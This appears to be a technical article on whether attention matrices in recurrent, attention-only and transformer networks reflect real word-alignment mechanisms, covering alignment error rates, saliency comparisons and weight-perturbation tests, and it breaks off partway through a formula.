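# Testing whether an attention matrix reflects a real alignment mechanism in recurrent and attention-only networks

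## Attention matrices and what they are taken to show

Attention is a component of many neural networks that turn one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. For each output position, the network computes a set of weights over the input positions and combines information from them in those proportions. The attention matrix contains these weights, with one row per output position and one column per input position. A heat map of the matrix often looks like a table of which input word goes with which output word, which translation researchers call an alignment. The heat map alone does not show whether the network actually matches input with output in this way.

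### From hidden states to attention weights

The networks in question have two halves. An encoder reads the input and produces one vector for each input position. A decoder then writes the output one word at a time, with a vector of its own at each output position. Both kinds of vector go by the name hidden state: a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that the network holds for one position of a sequence. In a recurrent network each hidden state depends on the one before it,

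$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the word at position $t$ and $F$ is a function whose parameters the network learns in training. Information about the first word can therefore reach the tenth position, though only by surviving nine updates on the way.

Early neural translation systems encoded the whole input sentence as one fixed-length vector, which the decoder used to produce the translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, so they let the decoder use all the encoder's hidden states at every step. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

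The computation has three steps. Write $h^D_s$ for the decoder's hidden state at output position $s$ and $h^E_t$ for the encoder's hidden state at input position $t$. The attention score says how well the two positions match. In the simplest version it is a dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$a_{st} = h^D_s \cdot h^E_t$$

A softmax over the input positions turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 for each output position:

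$$\alpha_{st} = \frac{e^{a_{st}}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{T} e^{a_{st'}}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the input. The context vector is then the sum of the encoder's hidden states, each multiplied by its weight:

$$c_s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{st}\, h^E_t$$

Bahdanau and colleagues computed the score with a small neural network that takes the decoder's previous state and an encoder state. The dot product comes from later work, and Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, use it for most of their analysis. (Anyone who works from their paper should know that the main text writes the softmax with its index running over output positions. The formula in the appendix sums over input positions, as above.)

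In this example, a decoder is translating "the green field" into the French "le champ vert" and has reached the second output word. The hidden states have only two entries, with invented values, and the decoder's state is (1, 2).

| Input word | Encoder state | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| green | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
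| field | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |

The weights form the second row of the attention matrix. The context vector is 0.042 × (2, −1) + 0.114 × (1, 0) + 0.844 × (1, 1), or about (1.04, 0.80), which is close to the state for "field". The network's last layer turns this vector into a score for each word in the French vocabulary, and in a well-trained network "champ" gets the highest score. On a heat map, the third cell of the row would be bright and the other two nearly dark.

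### Three networks, and what a transformer adds

Aitken and colleagues compare three networks that differ as little as possible. The first is recurrent and has no attention. The encoder's last hidden state becomes the decoder's starting state, and the decoder gets information about the input only through that state. The second network adds attention to this design. The third, the attention-only network, keeps the attention but removes the connection from each step to the next. Without that connection, the network would have no information about word order, so the researchers add to each word's vector a fixed vector $p_t$ that depends only on the word's position.

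| Network | Encoder's hidden state | What the output layer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent without attention | $F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ | decoder state |
| Recurrent with attention | $F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ | decoder state and context vector |
| Attention-only | $F(0, x_t + p_t)$ | context vector |

The last column is important for interpreting the attention matrices. In the attention-only network, everything the output layer receives has passed through the context vector. In the recurrent network with attention, the output layer also receives the decoder's state, which may hold information about the input that never went through the attention weights.

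Recurrence also spreads information between positions before attention is applied, which is called context mixing. A position then no longer represents its own word alone. Aitken and colleagues trained a recurrent network with attention and an attention-only network on a small artificial language of movement commands, in which "run twice" has to come out as "RUN RUN". In the recurrent network, the hidden state at "twice" depends on the verb before it, so the network processes "run twice" roughly as "run run". A bright cell at "twice" can therefore carry information about the verb "run". The attention-only network has no information about the verb at "twice", so it learns to attend to the preceding word instead. Bahdanau and colleagues intended context mixing from the start, running one recurrent network forwards and another backwards over the sentence so that each encoder state would summarise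 the words on both sides.

The transformer, the design behind current language models, replaces recurrence with far more attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) uses three learned projections to turn hidden states into queries, keys and values. The score between two positions is the dot product of a query from one and a key from the other, divided by the square root of the vectors' number of dimensions. The weights computed from these scores then multiply the values, which are the vectors passed between positions. Each attention layer runs eight such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own projections and therefore its own matrix. The decoder attends to the encoder, and both also use self-attention, in which the positions of one sequence attend to one another. The original encoder has six layers of self-attention, so its states are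 thoroughly mixed with context before the decoder reads them. The decoder also has six layers, each with a self-attention block and a block that reads the encoder, so the model produces 144 attention matrices for one sentence pair. Many later language models have only a decoder, in which each position attends to itself and to earlier positions in the same text.

### How the heat map became an explanation

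Bahdanau and colleagues presented attention as alignment from the outset. They called the scoring function an alignment model and interpreted each weight as the probability that an output word "is aligned to, or translated from" a given input word. They also wrote that the weight reflects the input position's importance for generating the next word. As evidence they printed four heat maps and concluded that the alignments "agree well with our intuition". Most of the weight runs along the diagonal, since English and French order their words similarly, and it leaves the diagonal where the grammar requires. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight jumped ahead to "Area" and then moved backwards. When it translated "the man" as "l' homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man" when producing "l'", which is sensible because the form of the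 French article depends on the noun that follows.

Researchers soon began interpreting attention weights outside translation too. A sentiment classifier, which judges whether a film review is favourable, has only one output and so one row of weights, with no alignment between two languages to compare it with. People still highlighted the heavily weighted words and took them as the reasons for the classification. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quotes a 2016 paper for the common view that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". It challenges the assumption behind this view, that the words with high weights are responsible for the output, and it began a dispute that centres on what happens when someone changes the weights. Vaswani and colleagues had also mentioned, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable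 models". *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) still described the weights as "a direct indication" of what is most important to a model, though it also urged extreme care in drawing conclusions from them.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that recurrent states are opaque, whereas attention weights are an explicit map from word to word. Researchers who looked at such maps in transformers also found heads whose weights follow recognisable grammatical patterns, such as linking a verb to its object, though these are still only patterns in the weights.

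### Four claims in one heat map

Consider again the bright cell that links "champ" to "field". Someone who takes it as showing the network's alignment mechanism may be asserting any of four things:

1. The matrix matches a correct alignment. "Champ" does translate "field".
2. The output depends on the weights. Had the weight gone elsewhere, the network would have written some other word.
3. What the network reads from the attended position determines the output word. The vector at "field" supplies the information that singles out "champ".
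4. The scores arise from identified parts of the hidden states. Somebody can point to what it was, in the decoder's state and in the state at "field", that made their dot product large.

A recurrent network with attention could produce a textbook alignment and still choose its words mainly from the decoder's own state, making little use of the alignment. A network can also perform well when its attention matrix is a poor word alignment. On the movement commands, the recurrent network with attention got at least 98% of words right, yet its matrix often shows several consecutive output words attending to the same input position, at the end of a sub-phrase. This works very well because the hidden state at that position already contains information from the whole sub-phrase.

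Even when a network's output depends on its attention weights, that dependence doesn't show what information the network uses. If moving weight away from "twice" changes the output, the weight mattered, but the information it let through may have been about "run". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models told not to use a particular word, and compares attention at the moment of decision when the model complies and when it fails. In the cases where most failures occur, the forbidden word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. The average weights were nearly the same for opposite outcomes, although averaging over heads and layers could have hidden a difference in a few heads. The paper cautions that attention weights are "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information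 use".

A researcher could establish that the alignment is correct, that the output depends on the weights, and what information the network reads, and still not know why the weight fell on "field". Finding out requires examining the hidden states that produced the score.

### Aligning by position and aligning by content

A diagonal attention matrix can come from matching by position or from matching by content. In one task studied by Aitken and colleagues, networks replace each letter with its place in the alphabet, so that B, A, C, A, D becomes 2, 1, 3, 1, 4. The networks solve this by position. The third decoder state matches the third encoder state whatever letter is there, so the matrix is diagonal for every input. In another task, networks sort letters, so that B, C, A, D becomes A, B, C, D. This match has to depend on which letters are present, and the researchers found, by splitting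 the hidden states into parts, that position contributes almost nothing to the scores. If the input is already in order, however, the sorting network should attend to the first letter, then the second, then the third, producing a diagonal indistinguishable by eye from the other network's.

Rearranging the input separates the two. If the bright cells stay where they were, the network aligns by position; if they move with the words, it aligns by content. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turn this into a definition for a single attention head. Fix the query, and let $L(x_j, j)$ be the score for the vector $x_j$ standing at position $j$. The head acts positionally on that input if shuffling the vectors among the positions leaves the score at each position unchanged:

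$$L(x_{\pi(j)}, j) = L(x_j, j) \quad \text{for every shuffle } \pi$$

It acts symbolically, their word for attending by content, if each vector keeps its score wherever it lands:

$$L(x_j, \pi(j)) = L(x_j, j) \quad \text{for every shuffle } \pi$$

A head can satisfy both conditions only if its scores are the same everywhere, because a score that ignores both content and position has nothing left to vary with. They also prove an approximate version, in which the variance of the scores across positions cannot exceed the sum of the average squared changes under the two kinds of shuffle. So a head with a sharp pattern cannot come close to satisfying both conditions, though it may be a mixture that comes close to neither. When they swapped blocks of a long prompt in Google's Gemma 2 model, some heads' weights followed the moved text and others' stayed put. A third group scored high on both measures,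 and those heads spread their weight almost evenly, as the theorem requires.

The same attention layer, trained on the same task, can learn to match words by position or by meaning, so knowing the task does not always reveal which kind of matching a network has learned. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single attention layer simple enough to solve mathematically. Its training objective has one solution that attends by position and another that attends by meaning. The positional solution fits better when there is little training data relative to the length of the word vectors, and the semantic one fits better once that ratio passes a sharp threshold. The layer is idealised and its inputs are random, so the threshold should not be assumed to hold for real translation systems.

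The difference affects behaviour. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a twelve-layer transformer with one head per layer on two puzzles of the same structure. In one, a number specifies how many places to hop back in the sequence; in the other, a letter identifies the earlier item to hop to. The number puzzle needed both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads. Models could solve the letter puzzle on substantially longer sequences. Two networks with equally tidy heat maps on short inputs may therefore perform differently on long ones.

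### Plausible, faithful and mechanistic

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two ways in which an interpretation, such as a heat map, can be good. It is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with the model's reasoning.

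Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or answers that humans have marked as correct. A faithful interpretation has to fit the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose a network outputs "vert" twice because it read "green" twice. A faithful matrix would put the weight on "green" both times, so it would score worse when compared with the correct alignment. Agreement with a correct alignment is therefore primarily evidence of plausibility, and inferring faithfulness from it requires a further argument. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every interpretation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful an interpretation is, for which model and task, and on what range of inputs.

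Calling the matrix part of an alignment mechanism is a stronger claim still. In the minimal definition given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for some phenomenon. For attention, the parts might be hidden states or their components, the activities are matching, weighting, summing and reading out, and the organisation is the order and wiring in which these happen. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that no single way of dividing a network into parts need be the right one, and that a good division supports prediction and intervention by letting someone say what would change if a given part changed. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, describe a mechanism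 as a chain, A → B → C, in which a missing arrow leaves a gap in the explanation. In the "champ" example, the weight of 0.844 is B, and the heat map does not show how the hidden states lead to that weight or how the weight leads to the French word.

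## Comparing attention with an independent alignment

The claim that a matrix matches a correct alignment is the easiest of the four to check. People who know both languages, or a program with no access to the attention weights, record which input words go with which output words, and a researcher counts how often the matrix matches their record. Translation researchers have made this comparison many times. On the same German and English sentences, their scores range from nearly as good as a dedicated alignment program's to worse than those of a baseline that uses no neural network. Much of that spread comes from which layer they used and which row of the matrix they paired with each output word.

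### The procedure

1. Obtain a reference that doesn't depend on the attention weights. It can be a reference alignment, in which people or a separate program have linked the words, or a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the input affects each output word.
2. Choose a layer and head. A simple recurrent network with attention has one matrix, but the original transformer has 48 that link its decoder to its encoder. Researchers often average the heads in a layer. They should make the choice on different sentences from the ones they score.
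3. Turn the weights into links, usually by linking each output word to the input word with the highest weight.
4. Score the agreement between the links and the reference. With a saliency map, skip the links and correlate the two tables directly.

Turning attention weights into links loses information. In the "l' homme" example from Bahdanau and colleagues, a strict alignment links "l'" to "the" alone. If "man" gets the larger weight, a sensible use of context counts as an error.

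The usual score is the alignment error rate, or AER, which Franz Josef Och and Hermann Ney introduced in 2000. Their annotators could mark a link as sure or, where the match was ambiguous, as possible. Let $A$ be the links from the attention matrix, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible links, with every sure link also counting as possible. Then

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

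Suppose the matrix yields 5 links, and the annotators marked 4 links as sure and 6 as possible, with the sure links also counted as possible. Three of the matrix's links are sure and a fourth is only possible, so the overlaps are 3 and 4. The AER is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or about 0.22, which many papers would report as 22. A perfect score is 0, and the error here comes from one link that nobody marked and one sure link that the matrix missed. There is no penalty for leaving out links that are only possible.

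### Recurrent networks

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, trained two recurrent networks to translate German into English. In one, the decoder received its own previous output vector, which carried information about where the previous step had attended. They compared each network's attention with hand-made word links in 508 sentence pairs. Most later studies of German and English use the same set. The alignment error rate was 0.60 for the plain network, 0.37 for the one with feedback, and 0.31 for GIZA++, a statistical word-alignment program. The network with feedback also translated better than the plain one.

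The results for separate parts of speech suggest that closer agreement with the alignment doesn't always mean better translation. On average, the network with feedback put 54% of its attention weight on the words that the annotators had linked. The share was 68% for nouns and only 49% for verbs, yet the network predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. Much of the other weight for verbs went to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects, all of which can affect how a verb should be translated. Ghader and Monz conclude that translating verbs requires attention to these other words, because agreement with the alignment correlates only weakly with prediction accuracy for verbs. The low correlation shows that the network can translate a verb well without close agreement, but not that it needs the weight on the subject or the adverb. Testing that would require shifting the weight away from those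 words and checking whether the verb predictions get worse.

### Transformers, layer by layer

A single score for a transformer's attention means little because its layers differ so much. In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) averaged the attention heads within each of six decoder layers. For German to English, the alignment error rate (AER) was 90% or higher in the three lowest layers, 32.6% in the fifth and 56.3% in the sixth. They suggest that the lower layers are still building a representation of the output so far, and that the fifth layer then retrieves the relevant information from the encoder.

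*On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) includes a crude baseline that every such study should have. It links each word to the word in the other sentence most strongly associated with it in the training text, measured by how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. For Chinese to English, the baseline had an alignment error rate (AER) of 65.7, and the best layer of a six-layer transformer had a much lower rate of 45.2. For German to English, the baseline's AER was 53.0, and no layer of the six-layer transformer did better.

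The choice of layer also affects comparisons between architectures. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) reported attention AERs of 38.5 for a convolutional network, 42.8 for a recurrent one and 53.4 for a transformer. But they took the transformer's weights from its final layer, which in Garg and colleagues' network aligned words far less accurately than the layer below. This choice may explain some of the transformer's apparent disadvantage.

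### A matrix shifted by one word

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention weights of six recurrent translation systems with alignments from fast-align, a statistical alignment program. They counted how often the input word with the highest attention weight was the one fast-align had linked to the output word. The two matched for 72.5% to 78.0% of output words in five of the systems, but for only 14.9% in the German-to-English system. The example heat map for this system looks like an ordinary alignment shifted by one position. The system's translations were good, and Koehn and Knowles said they knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch.

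The comparison is difficult partly because a network computes its attention weights before it selects the output word. Ding and colleagues consider a translation that could continue with either of two words, each translating a different part of the input. Both words get the same row of weights, so the row can't be the right alignment for both.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, turned this into a correction for transformers. At each step the decoder receives the word it has just written and produces the next one, and its hidden state might represent either. They trained small networks to recover both words from that state. The networks recovered more than 98% of the received words at every layer, but at most 83.5% of the words about to be produced. Chen and colleagues therefore took each word's alignment from the following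 row, which the decoder computes when that word is its input. In the "champ" example, the alignment of "champ" would come from the third row instead of the second. For German to English, the AER fell from 33.3 to 20.9, close to the 18.8 of GIZA++.

The table gives the AER of each layer for German to English in three six-layer transformers.

| Decoder layer | Garg and colleagues, word's own row | Li and colleagues, word's own row | Chen and colleagues, following row |
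|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 72.1 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 94.5 | 56.7 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 32.6 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| 6 | 56.3 | 94.0 | 81.5 |

Layer 3 is the worst layer in one column and the best in another. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that lower layers align the word just written and higher layers align the word to come. Earlier researchers had chosen a layer by scoring every layer on the test sentences, which inflates the result. Chen and colleagues instead trained a second network to translate in the opposite direction and chose the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best with each other. This method selected layer 3 without using any hand-made links.

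None of this fully explains why the recurrent system's attention was shifted. All six of Koehn and Knowles's systems computed their weights before selecting a word, but only one had shifted attention, so this order of computation makes a shift possible but not inevitable.

The correction also changes what the score measures. The network computes the following row after it has written the word, so those weights can't have helped to select it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) make this objection in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* and use each word's own row in their analysis, although it gives worse alignments. The following row is therefore the better choice for aligning words, but it can't explain why the network wrote "champ".

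### Bad alignments that explain the output

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then examined the errors in the best layer of their German-to-English transformer, which had an AER of 47.7. Of these errors, 60.6% linked an output word to the German sentence's end marker or final full stop. The output word "gentlemen", for example, had a large weight there, although it translates neither token.

Attention passes on vectors called values, and the network had learned to give the end marker a value of almost zero length. When nearly all the weight goes there, the decoder receives almost nothing from the German sentence and has to rely on the English it has already written. Ferrando and Costa-jussà checked this by adding a little random noise to the vectors of the German words, then separately to those of the preceding English words, and measuring how much the probability of the next word varied. "Gentlemen"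 depended heavily on the English, above all on "ladies". Across the test set, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words put more than half their weight on the two end positions, compared with 6.8% of numerals, which are hard to guess from context. In one of five training runs, the full stop had the near-zero value instead.

A poor AER therefore isn't evidence that the matrix misrepresents the network. The weight on the end marker fits how the network arrived at "gentlemen", although no annotator would draw that link. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the weight is implausible but, to a limited extent, faithful. A reference alignment cannot record that a word came mainly from the output so far, so AER counts every such case as a mistake. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the two end positions and took the highest remaining weight, the AER fell to 39.3, so the remaining weights contained some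 of the missing alignment.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result without using attention weights. They replaced each input word in turn with a vector of zeros and linked each output word to the input word whose replacement lowered its probability most. For output words that depended mainly on the source sentence, these links had an AER of 33.9. For the roughly 30% that depended mainly on the preceding output, the AER was 65.2. Those words are hard to align by any method that relies on the network, because the network makes little use of the source when predicting them.

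Ferrando and Costa-jussà also claim in their title that the weights "largely explain" the predictions, but their evidence for this is weaker. They show, mostly with one example sentence, that the amount of information attention passes on rises and falls with their noise-based estimate, and that the pattern across parts of speech is as they would expect. They did not test whether changing the weights changes the predicted word.

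### Good alignments with another cause

A matrix can also match a reference for reasons that have little to do with how the network translates. Garg and colleagues deliberately produced a clear case. They arbitrarily picked one head in the fifth layer and added a penalty to the training objective whenever its weights departed from a given alignment. In their larger German-to-English network, the ordinary attention of that layer had an AER of 66.8 and the trained head had 31.1, while the BLEU score was 33.1 in both cases. When the head was trained to match GIZA++ alignments and could see the whole English sentence as it aligned, the AER fell to 17.5 and BLEU was still 33.1.

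They supervised only one head so that the network could still rely on the others. The equal BLEU scores show that the match can improve greatly without changing translation quality, though they don't prove that the network ignored the trained head. The match and translation quality can also diverge during ordinary training. In the English-to-German direction, the AER was lowest, at 42.7, after five passes through the data, but had risen to 66.5 by the end of training.

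Similar word order is a more common cause of misleading matches. German, French and English sentences often follow roughly the same order, so a head that attends purely by position will get many links right. A researcher should therefore score a plain diagonal alignment as well as the co-occurrence baseline, and look separately at sentences in which the order changes. Even if the match holds up in these tests, it shows only that the weights fall on the right words. The output layer may still be getting its information from the decoder's own state.

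### Saliency maps and speech

A hand-made alignment records facts about two languages. A saliency map is at least about the network, so it looks like the better reference, but the map depends a great deal on how one makes it. Ding and colleagues computed saliency from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to an input word's vector would change the probability of the output word. For their transformer, the plain gradients gave an AER of 77.7, much worse than attention. Averaging the gradients over 30 slightly noisy copies of the input brought it down to 36.4. A researcher who compared attention with the first map and one who compared it with the second could easily disagree about the same network. (Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients, in text classifiers, and usually found weak correlations.)

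The most thorough comparison of this kind is on speech. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) examines cross-attention, a decoder's attention to its encoder, in three speech-to-text models. The researchers trained the base model, which has 125 million parameters and transcribes English, on about 3,000 hours of speech. The other two have 474 million and 878 million parameters, were trained on more than 150,000 hours, and transcribe and translate English and Italian. The test material came from the European Parliament.

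Their saliency method starts from a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy by time and frequency. It divides the picture into patches, blanks each patch with a probability of one half, and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next piece of text change. After 20,000 trials, the patches whose removal changed the probabilities most get the highest values. Attention weights have no frequency axis, so the researchers reduced the saliency map to time alone by keeping the highest value in each time window. For the base model, the saliency maps took about 27 hours to compute, while the transcriptions and their attention weights took two and a half minutes. That difference is why people would like to use attention weights alone.

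These are the correlations for the base model:

| Decoder layer | Weakest head | Strongest head | Average of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.455 | 0.443 |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.512 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.374 | 0.521 | 0.578 |
| 6 | 0.322 | 0.517 | 0.588 |

In every layer except the third, averaging the heads gives a higher correlation than the best single head. Averaging over all the layers as well gives a correlation of 0.577. In the larger models, the best correlation for each task and language ranged from about 0.49 for translation from Italian into English to about 0.64 for English transcription.

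Papi and colleagues summarise this by writing that cross-attention captures "only about 50% of input relevance". That figure is a correlation coefficient written as a percentage. The usual way to turn a correlation into a share is to square it, and the best layer's correlation of 0.588 squared is about 0.35. That layer's weights therefore account for about 35% of the variance in the saliency map, which is not the same as 35% of "relevance".

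The researchers then blanked the encoder's hidden states instead of patches of sound, and made a second saliency map from the results. Attention correlated better with this map. With the layers averaged, the correlation for the base model rose from 0.577 to 0.752. Across all the models and tasks, the rise was between 0.03 and 0.18. Papi and colleagues take it as a measure of context mixing, which they put at 6.6% to 16.7%. This makes sense, because a map of the input includes the sound around a given moment, while attention weights can only fall on the encoder state that has absorbed it. As with "twice" and "run", an input-based reference makes the cell look wrong, even if the decoder used exactly the state that the matrix shows.

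The rise is a rough measurement, though, because the two maps differ in more than context mixing. The input map has lost its frequency axis, and the researchers blanked states more often than patches of sound. Mixing in the encoder also doesn't explain why the agreement is no higher than 0.752.

Papi and colleagues also ran a test that needs no reference. They blanked the parts of the audio that a map ranks highest, 5% at a time, and measured how quickly the transcription got worse. A higher score means a better map. For the base model, attention scored 41.2, the time-only saliency map 52.9 and the full saliency map 91.3. Attention trails the time-only map by 11.7 points, and the remaining 38.4 points of its gap to the full map come from having no frequency axis, which no attention matrix over time could supply. The missing frequency axis also weakens the reference. Papi and colleagues defend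 their saliency method, which they call a "silver" standard, by citing scores above 90, but they correlated attention with the time-only map, which scored 52.9.

### Timestamps and alignment heads

Speech researchers also use cross-attention to work out when each word was spoken. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, found that only some heads in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, align words with the audio accurately. They fed Whisper the known transcript letter by letter and used just those heads. The resulting timestamps were more accurate than those of earlier methods at tolerances of 20 to 100 milliseconds. Earlier evaluations had typically allowed errors of more than 200 milliseconds, so a timestamp could be wrong by the length of a short word and still count as correct.

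Papi and colleagues suggest averaging heads to make timestamps more reliable, whereas Yeh and colleagues get good results by discarding most heads. These results are compatible because the studies compare attention with different references. A timestamp records when the speaker said a word, while a saliency map estimates which sound affected the output, and that may include the words on either side.

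In a decoder-only language model, the source text is only part of the prompt. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a simultaneous translation system built on Google's Gemma. Its developers used GPT-5-mini to link words in some sample translations to source words. They then scored every head by how often its most heavily weighted source position was the linked one, and kept the best eight for each language pair. This score compares only source positions, but the attention weights sum to 1 over the whole prompt. In a diagnostic run on 78 texts, 17% of the weight fell on the source text and 81% on other parts of the prompt, so a high score for one of these heads describes where only a small part of its attention goes.

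References like these can be wrong, so it is useful to repeat the selection with a different aligner. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing one language model with another as the aligner left all of the top 50 heads for English unchanged, and 48 of the top 50 for Chinese. This suggests that the choice of heads doesn't depend much on which of the two models is used, though both may share some mistakes.

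*LLM-ForcedAligner* (2026) notes that word boundaries in speech are ambiguous even in careful manual annotation. Its developers trained their system mostly on timestamps from an older alignment program, and they acknowledge that it learned to fit that program's predictions. If an attention head's boundary differs from the reference by 20 milliseconds, either one could be wrong.

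## Changing the attention weights to see whether the output changes

An attention matrix can match a reference alignment even when the network's output hardly depends on the matrix. To test for dependence, researchers change the attention weights, keep the rest of the network fixed, and compare the outputs. Jain and Wallace did this with text classifiers in 2019 and found that very different weights often gave nearly the same output. The dispute that followed was about small recurrent networks of a kind few people now build, so its numerical results are mostly of historical interest. Researchers still use the tests, though, and the results are still just as easy to misread.

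### Four ways to change a row of weights

The row for "champ" in the earlier example shows what three of the changes do. They leave the encoder's states the same and change only the proportions in which the network mixes them.

| Change | the | green | field | Context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 | (1.04, 0.80) |
| Permute (one possible shuffle) | 0.844 | 0.042 | 0.114 | (1.84, −0.73) |
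| Freeze to uniform | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | (1.33, 0.00) |
| Zero the largest and rescale | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 | (1.27, −0.27) |

The researcher then checks whether the output layer would still choose "champ". For the fourth change, the researcher searches for weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the output almost the same. In this example only one row gives exactly the original context vector, because three weights that sum to 1 leave two free numbers and the vector fixes both. A film review of 179 words leaves 178 free numbers, and a classifier that decides only between favourable and unfavourable outputs a single probability, so probably more than one row of weights gives that probability.

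| Test | Held constant | Measured | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute | Hidden states, trained parameters | Change in output over many shuffles | A large change: the output depends on where the weight falls |
| Search for distant weights | Hidden states, parameters and, nearly, the output | How far the weights can move | A long distance: other weights would have given the same output |
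| Uniform weights in a trained network | Hidden states (in a classifier), parameters | Loss of accuracy | A large loss: this network depends on its weights |
| Uniform weights with retraining | Architecture, training data | Loss of accuracy | A large loss: this design needs selective attention for the task |
| Zero the largest weight | Hidden states, parameters, ratios among the other weights | Change in output, compared with zeroing a random weight | A larger change: the top position matters more than a typical one |

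A small change in output is harder to interpret than a large one because the same information may be available at several positions, or may reach the output by a route that bypasses the attention weights. In recurrent encoders, the hidden states can be so similar that any weighting of them gives nearly the same context vector, and in transformers, other heads may compensate. A large change can also be misleading if the output goes wrong only because the new context vector is unlike any in training.

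### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace trained bidirectional recurrent networks to classify film reviews, news stories, tweets and hospital notes, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each test item they shuffled the weights 100 times and took the median change in the output, measured as total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

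Here $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ are the predicted class probabilities before and after changing the attention weights. With two classes, the distance is the change in the probability of either one. In one negative review, the heat map highlighted "waste", but shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

They then searched for weights far from the original ones, allowing the output to change by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the distance between two rows of weights as Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each row with the average of the two. It ranges from 0 for identical rows to about 0.69 for rows that put weight on entirely different positions. For the same review, they found a row that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave essentially the same prediction. Every dataset had many items for which very different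 weights kept the output within these limits.

The main exception was hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes. Shuffling the weights for these notes changed the prediction a great deal. The researchers thought this was probably because a few words in such notes are near-certain signs of the disease.

Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading. But because of context mixing, the hidden state at "was" may contain information about "waste", so the two rows of attention weights could give the network the same information from different positions. The heat map would then be misleading about words, as they concluded, but it may still correctly show which hidden state the network used.

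### Weights that a network could have produced

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the weights can't be varied independently of the components that compute them, because training adjusts the attention scores and the output layer together. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the trained network and chosen new ones for each item separately, so no network had ever produced the adversarial weights. They had partly conceded this, noting that such weights might be unlikely under the attention component.

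Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks as adversaries. Each one learned to imitate the outputs of an ordinary network while moving its weights away from that network's, by minimising

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

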